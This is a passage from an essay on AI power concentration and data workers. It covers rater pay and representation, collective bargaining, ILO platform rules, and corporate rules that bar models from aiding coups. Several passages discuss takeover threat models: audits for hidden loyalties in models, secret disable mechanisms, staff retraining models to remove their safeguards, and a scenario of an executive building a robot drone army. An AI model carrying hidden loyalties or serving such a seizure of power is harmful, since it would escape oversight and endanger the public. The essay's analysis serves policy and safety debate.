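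Data workers would therefore be an obvious group for safety researchers to study. AI companies have needed them for years, yet they have won almost no say over training. If being needed were enough to make institutions serve people, data workers should have done better. Some also produce the ratings that help AI systems replace other workers, and AI feedback is already replacing part of their own work. Their experience suggests that many people could lose influence well before AI can do every job.

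The people who label data or rate answers are almost absent from the main safety texts. Forethought's report discusses soldiers, civil servants and AI company employees, but its main text never mentions these workers. Its reference list includes a study by Hickel and colleagues of unequal labor exchange in the world economy, but the main text does not discuss the subject. Drago and Laine's account of job losses starts with graduates whom large companies recruit from the best universities, and the company organization chart it describes does not include a contractor in Nairobi.

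One reason for the omission is that these texts focus on who could stop a powerful group, and a few thousand raters probably could not. But raters might notice things that outsiders cannot. If an executive wanted a model to favor him, a rating guide could contain some of the evidence. Contractors would then be a useful safeguard, provided no harsh secrecy agreement stopped them from reporting strange instructions. Forethought recommends protecting whistleblowers, and that protection could easily cover a vendor's staff.

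### Where the remedies conflict

Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to misuse the model, but also rules out projects such as Jacaranda Health's Swahili version of Llama 2. Forethought proposes to avoid both problems by sharing powerful capabilities with auditors, legislators from all parties, safety institutes and sometimes journalists. This would make a coup harder, but a health charity would still have no model to adapt, and someone would still have to decide who could be trusted with access.

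Licensing involves a similar trade-off. Requiring developers to get approval for dangerous work could stop a reckless project, but a large company can afford the lawyers and security staff more easily than a university can. Forethought itself lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading company could stay ahead. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring licenses only for the most powerful models, which few small organizations can build anyway.

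Many people who fear coups worry about public ownership. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Forethought opposes putting all advanced development into one project unless other risks make it necessary, because outsiders would struggle to inspect it and no comparable rival could check it. Forethought concedes that a single project could reduce racing and improve security. If a government goes ahead with such a project, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalization. A left critic could see that partnership as public money for companies that are already too powerful.

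The disagreement is smaller if public ownership means computers for universities and hospitals, because more organizations could then use advanced AI. A secret national laboratory would have the opposite effect, whether a left-wing or right-wing government ran it.

Safety researchers disagree about antitrust. Those who fear a coup have a reason to want several strong developers, but those who worry more about losing control of AI may want fewer, because rivals push each other to release models before they are safe. Antitrust action could also come too late to work. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a monopoly after the company has automated its factories, and the chief executive responds by having robots build an army of tiny drones.

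Protecting workers can backfire as well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to people but not to AI, which gives employers another reason to automate. Higher pay for raters could encourage laboratories to use more AI feedback. The usual left-wing answer is to tax or regulate AI too, which is compatible with the safety argument.

Finally, a measure that weakens one powerful group may strengthen another. Hadshar gives the example of audits for hidden loyalties, which could prevent a company from staging a coup. The same audits would also expose a secret mechanism that a well-meaning company had built to disable its systems if a government abused them. Relying on such a mechanism would mean trusting the company to use it well, which critics of concentrated power object to.

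### Can a company's rules restrain the company?

Forethought wants AI companies to write rules against coups for their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation.

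A rule like this can restrain an executive who acts alone as well as a customer. Suppose he asks the company's model to plan the takeover of an election commission. If the model refuses and the system records the request, he has to involve engineers who might object. Forethought also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a rule that a determined leader could get around might prevent some attempts.

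This protection is much less effective against a company whose leaders agree with each other. They can rewrite the document and train the model again. They may not even need to rewrite it, because AI companies often keep versions of their models with few safeguards for research, and staff can retrain a model to remove its rules. The soldier in Anthropic's comparison is harder to overrule because his commander cannot change his conscience.

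The rule binds the company only if other people can detect or stop a change. Forethought suggests that several people review the code used to develop a model, and that different teams control different stages of the work. The company could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that later tampering would be detectable. Outside auditors would need access to the training data and preferably the code. A contract could fix the rules for models a government buys, since neither party can normally change its terms alone. These measures matter more than the exact wording of the rule, but they are slower and more expensive.

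A rule's wording still matters in unclear cases. Forethought warns against training a model to follow whatever the person who wrote a rule intended, because that person might have intentions that no reader could find in the text. Giving the decision to a committee doesn't solve the problem, since a model that always obeyed the committee would let it take power instead.

Even a perfectly enforced rule against illegitimate power would not address most of the left's complaint. A company can buy a smaller rival, cut the price it pays a labeling firm or rewrite its chatbot's principles overnight without breaking the law or staging a coup. Left critics object that the law lets a few owners make such decisions for so many people, and a model that obeys the law will help them do it.

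### Signs of convergence

Concern about concentrated power is now common among AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. The experts rated "power centralization" fourth out of 24 risks for severity, at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Three risks tied for first at 3.49, so the exact order means little. When asked to pick their three main worries, 23.5% of the experts included power centralization, which placed it behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

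On average, the experts put the chance that power centralization would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. The broad definition of "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion (about 0.1% of the world's annual output) and severe damage to democracy.

The survey is weaker evidence of agreement than the ranking suggests, because its definition of power centralization also covered unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality. An economist worried about wages and a researcher worried about robot armies could both have given it a high score while disagreeing about what to do. Competition between developers was one of the three risks that scored 3.49, and breaking up a large company could intensify that competition.

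Some advocates of an alliance between AI safety and AI ethics argue that whether the worst result of AI is exploitation or extinction, the cause is a few companies making decisions for everyone without being accountable to anyone. They conclude that both communities should work together to restrict what these companies can develop. This is a good argument for a joint campaign on inspections or company transparency, but it is less convincing for a general halt to training, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe while leaving many raters without work, as happened to some labelers when Sama dropped its OpenAI project.

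Practical cooperation began to grow in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI and extinction, at their institute in Berkeley that February. Alex McCoy, head of "left coalition" at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centers can draw crowds that warnings about extinction cannot. He traces both sets of concerns to billionaires who face no effective limits.

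These alliances are still small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer reported that the group was mostly white and male, with signs that most passersby would not have understood, although an AI-generated picture of the protest showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. One demand was that chief executives agree to pause if all the others did.

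The commentator Anton Leicht opposes turning AI safety into a popular movement. He fears that a coalition with many causes would drop extinction risk from its demands, since popular measures are not always good policy. He also thinks the field could lose its reputation for expertise. McCoy answers that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that organized groups will shape it.

McCoy also argues that a movement should center the people most affected, because they will fight hardest. Transformer lists content moderators in Nairobi among those with the least representation in AI safety. These moderators would have their own reason to be wary of a coalition, because its leaders might keep a clause about coups in the final bill but trade away one about subcontractors.

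## What would taking the critiques up require?

Alignment researchers could act on some of the critiques themselves, because they decide what their papers report and often help write the guides that raters follow. The rest depends mainly on companies' contracts and on the law, since researchers cannot set the wages a vendor pays or give a tribe the right to sue.

| Who would act | Main changes | Alignment research or law? |
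|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report raters' pay, instructions and right to refuse, and test whether conditions change ratings | Alignment research |
| AI companies | Name intermediaries, and write pay, care and exit terms into contracts | Company policy, with law for companies that refuse |
| AI companies and raters | Let elected raters contest the rating guide | Alignment research for the procedure, law to protect the representatives |
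| Communities and information producers | Give or refuse consent as a group, and share the benefits | Law, with research on tracing data through training |
| Funders | Pay for studies that AI companies do not control | Alignment research, where its funders agree |
| Governments | Make clients share liability, and protect bargaining | Law |

### What researchers can report and test

A paper that uses human ratings could state in half a page who employed the raters, where they lived and whether they could refuse a task without losing work. It could give their hourly pay, counting unpaid time spent waiting at the computer. It could also attach the full instructions, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2022. Conferences could reject papers that leave this information out.

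Researchers could also test whether job security changes ratings. Two groups of raters would compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, and one group, chosen at random, would get guaranteed hours and a right to appeal rejected work. If 60% of the raters on ordinary terms preferred answer A, detecting a shift of three percentage points would take about 4,200 independent comparisons in each group by the usual statistical standards. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so if each rater made 50 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 25,000. At two minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, wages for both groups would come to about $25,000, which a university team could afford. However, a few weeks of guaranteed hours would be a poor substitute for a secure job.

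### Contracts with intermediaries

In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used, according to SOMO. Publishing the names would cost almost nothing, and it would help workers find their colleagues and show inspectors where to look.

A company can also put labor standards into its contracts. Amazon, for example, could add them to its cybersecurity checks on vendors. A useful contract would set minimum pay for every hour at the computer, limit the time anyone spends on graphic material, fund counselors whom the vendor does not employ, and require a person to review account suspensions. It would also need to state how much of the price goes to the worker, since OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and some of Sama's agents took home less than $1.50.

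In *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, Okolo and Tano (2024) want American companies to follow American standards on wages and conditions wherever they outsource. A local living wage is probably a more workable floor for pay, because American wages could price some workers out of a job. That risk does not justify giving workers worse counseling or a weaker right to refuse. Okolo and Tano also praise Karya, a data company started by former Microsoft researchers. They report that it pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage and gives them royalties. Karya shows that a vendor can offer much better terms, but not that it could do so on every project.

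The contract could also specify what a client owes workers when it leaves, as Meta left Sama. Three months' pay for 1,000 people on Sama's minimum salary would cost about $714,000.

### What a raise would cost

Imagine an AI company with revenue running at $65 billion a year. It uses 10,000 raters for 2,000 hours each and decides to pay them $5 an hour more:

10,000 workers × 2,000 hours × $5 = $100 million a year

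This is about 0.15% of the company's revenue. The same raise would lift Grace's pay at Sama from roughly $1.30 an hour to $6.30. If the company also paid all 10,000 raters $15 an hour for three hours of waiting a week, 50 weeks a year, it would spend another $22.5 million.

The cost would be much higher if vendors took their usual share. OpenAI paid Sama about nine times what an agent took home. If a vendor raised its price in that proportion, each extra $5 in wages would cost the client $45, and the total would be $900 million, or 1.4% of revenue. A contract that sets the amount that goes to wages would avoid this. Even without that markup, a company that is losing money would have to raise the extra $100 million from investors, however large its revenue.

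### Why low cost has not been enough

Employers can usually fill data-labeling jobs without paying more. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Ephantus Kanyugi of the association said that when frustrated workers leave, employers "already have someone in the pipeline".

Clients may have a legal reason not to set wages and counseling rules for their vendors' workers. Doing so might strengthen the argument, made against Meta in Motaung's case, that the vendor is only the client's agent. A law that made clients liable either way would remove this reason.

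*Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) argues that companies deliberately organize work through layers of contractors. If so, few will give up the arrangement just because the alternative is cheap. Image may matter too, since a United Nations article (2023) suggests that recognizing how much human labor AI needs would overshadow more exciting stories about it.

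The demand for more money is the easiest to meet, because paying more leaves the company in charge. If raters could contest instructions, or communities could refuse to supply data, they would sometimes slow training or stop part of it.

### Elected raters

One workable form of worker voice would be a body of elected representatives. Everyone who had worked at least 50 hours on a company's projects in the past three months could vote, whichever vendor paid them. The company would pay representatives for their time, and no vendor could close a representative's account during their term or for a year afterward without an independent decision. Electing representatives across vendors would keep the body in place when the company switched vendors.

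Raters could ask a representative to challenge any instruction that seemed wrong to them. Suppose the team that writes the rating guide instructs raters to mark down answers that mention trade unions when a user asks about unpaid wages. The representative would file an objection, and the team would have ten working days to reply in writing. If they still disagreed, a panel of one representative, one researcher and an independent chair would give a ruling that all raters could read.

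The panel's ruling should bind the company on safety and on whether an instruction is clear. The company should be able to overrule the panel on the model's values, but only if it publishes an explanation. Raters know how a guide works in practice, but the chatbot's users did not choose them, and giving them the final decision would move control from one small group to another. In the example, the company would have to explain publicly why it wanted its chatbot to avoid mentioning unions.

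Raters also need to see what happens when they disagree. The company could give them a log of how they split on a sample of prompts, who settled each disagreement and why. It would also keep minority ratings in its data and not count them as errors unless the question had a checkable answer. Otherwise raters would still have a reason to guess what the majority or the client wants.

Secrecy clauses would need a written exception that lets workers describe a task to a doctor, a union, a regulator or an elected representative. Under Appen's terms, which Dias quotes, workers must not use outside groups or chats to discuss confidential information. A revised clause would still protect users' conversations and unreleased models. A worker who found a task dangerous could also stop immediately and keep her pay while a representative examined it.

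Surveying raters is much easier than having them elect representatives, and a survey can reach people who would never vote or stand for election. Okolo and Tano go further than surveys by proposing that annotators help create and refine guidelines. But the company chooses a survey's questions and can ignore the answers, and a rater who fears losing her account may say everything is fine. Elected representatives can raise subjects the company never asked about, and the company has to respond. A company could use both, with surveys to check whether the representatives' concerns are widely shared.

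Staff at Google DeepMind are demanding some similar protections, including an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

The scheme would work least well for freelancers who rate answers for a few hours a month and never meet one another. Turnout among them might be low, and vendors could favor applicants who seemed unlikely to complain.

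### Collective bargaining for information

Most people whose text trains a model have no contract they could renegotiate. Community licenses can help when one group holds a distinct archive. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a way for much larger and looser groups to negotiate.

Vincent and colleagues start from a market failure. A newspaper might spend $50,000 investigating a polluted river, but copying the article costs almost nothing. Competition pushes the price of information toward the cost of copying it, so the newspaper cannot recover what it spent. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopoly have helped keep some information worth producing. Vincent and colleagues think AI weakens copyright in particular, because a model can extract facts and ideas that copyright does not cover.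 The gains then go to whoever has the capital to exploit them, and other people publish less or keep more secret. At the extreme, pools of capital merge until one or a few people control them.

To prevent this, journalists, researchers, artists, chatbot users and other groups would appoint trusted organizations to negotiate with AI companies for them. The organizations could demand payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what it builds.

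People would gain from bargaining together. Suppose the articles of 200 local newspapers are together worth $10 million to an AI company, but losing any one newspaper would reduce that value by only $5,000 because the others cover similar stories. A newspaper that bargains alone can then hope for at most $5,000, so all 200 bargaining separately can hope for at most $1 million. If they can credibly threaten to withhold everything at once, they can bargain over the full $10 million.

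Groups negotiating with AI companies could withhold new articles, research and recordings, and block crawlers used to get around the negotiations. They could not take back what companies had already copied, so they would have the most power over news and other information that goes out of date. Vincent and colleagues also want groups to keep some data private for testing models, since an audit is more reliable if the model has not been trained on the material.

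Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle, because competitors who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create safe harbors, which are rules that declare such agreements lawful. Copyright law would also matter, because companies have little reason to negotiate for public material if they may train on any text they can reach.

Vincent and colleagues call this the shortest and perhaps only path to their goal. That claim is too strong for an untried proposal that depends on new legal protection. A guild might mostly serve its biggest members, and they concede in a footnote that organized labor could form an unhealthy cartel. In *We Need a Worker-Centric Approach to AI Policy*, Kilic points to the strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, which ended in agreements with the studios. This is a partial precedent, because writers and actors can halt a production,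 while the scattered users of an online forum would find it much harder to act together.

The proposal only partly addresses the data-colonialism critique. A tribe needs the power to permanently refuse to sell its recordings, as well as a better price if it agrees. The law would have to recognize the tribe's claim as a group, make developers disclose where their training data came from, and penalize them for ignoring a refusal.

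### Independent money

Vincent and colleagues ask AI safety advocates to fund and campaign for collective bargaining. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Workers in the US Global AI Research Agenda* makes a smaller request, for research that maps how workers in the data supply chain are employed. That research needs funding from outside the companies it studies, and a grant agreement that gives those companies no right to approve the results. A funder of alignment research could begin at almost no cost by requiring grantees to report the pay and conditions of any raters they hire.

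### What the new labor rules cover

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted a binding convention on platform work, which Kenyan workers had demanded. It covers online tasks such as data labeling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Platforms would have to explain, on request, significant decisions against a worker and, where appropriate, involve a human in reviewing account closures.

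The convention also lets workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, interprets this in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* as covering exposure to harmful content online. A court might take a narrower view, since the harm from reading accounts of abuse often builds up over months.

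ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would still leave large gaps in raters' protection. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and tells governments to consider it for everyone else. A draft from the ILAW Network (2026) would have allowed contractors along a subcontracting chain to be held liable for wages. The adopted text leaves governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, and an AI company that only buys ratings may count as neither. It also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a vendor could cite that requirement to keep its clients' names secret.

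HapaKenya reported that the Kenyan coalition had objected to policies that sent local workers to the Netherlands to settle disputes. Under the convention, the law of the country where people do the work should "preferably" apply, which allows exceptions. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it. The United States voted against the convention.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put Europe's Platform Work Directive into national law by the December 2 deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing systems that monitor or evaluate workers, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains. This requirement doesn't cover rating guides, but it probably covers software that compares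 a rater's answers with the client's preferred ones, so representatives might gain some influence over how platforms punish raters who disagree with the client.

The EU directive on platform work lets national governments make platforms and intermediaries jointly liable, and Poland's draft law extends the presumption of employment to intermediaries, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Extending liability to the AI company at the top of the contracting chain would help raters more than any paper an alignment team could write.

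### Would reform backfire?

Companies could respond to higher standards by moving the work elsewhere. This is a serious risk when one country or vendor raises standards alone, but less so when the buyer's contract sets the same standard everywhere. Companies also choose locations for reasons other than cost, such as the languages people speak. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found poor conditions in the United States too, so relocation would not always take work away from well-protected people.

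Automation is harder to prevent. But if AI feedback already costs a tenth as much as human ranking, companies have a strong reason to automate whatever they can even at present wages. Raising pay by a few dollars would mainly affect tasks where the choice between human and AI feedback was already close. The workers who lost those tasks would need notice and severance pay.

Small developers would find some of these standards much harder to afford. A start-up with 200 full-time raters and $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the same $5 raise. Governments could require elections and outside audits only of large buyers. But basic pay rules should apply to small companies too, because otherwise they would compete at their workers' expense. Vincent and colleagues suggest a data commons that everyone except the market leaders could use freely.

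Writing half a page about raters and running an occasional experiment would take little time from alignment researchers' other work. Some will worry about losing focus, and they would be right to leave wage negotiations to other people. But ignoring raters' working conditions can let a chatbot's judgments into data that should come from humans. Dias found that badly paid Brazilians, short of time and guidance, had used ChatGPT to help classify posts for Meta.

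Critics who want laboratories to stop building general-purpose AI worry that fair contracts would make the project look respectable. A label such as "ethically sourced" could have that effect, especially if a company awarded it to itself. But data workers have rent to pay now, whatever happens to the laboratories. Reforms that let people refuse carry less of this risk, because people can use that power to oppose the project. Raters could stop a task, for example, and a tribe could withhold its archive. A raise gives workers less of this power, although savings make it easier to quit.
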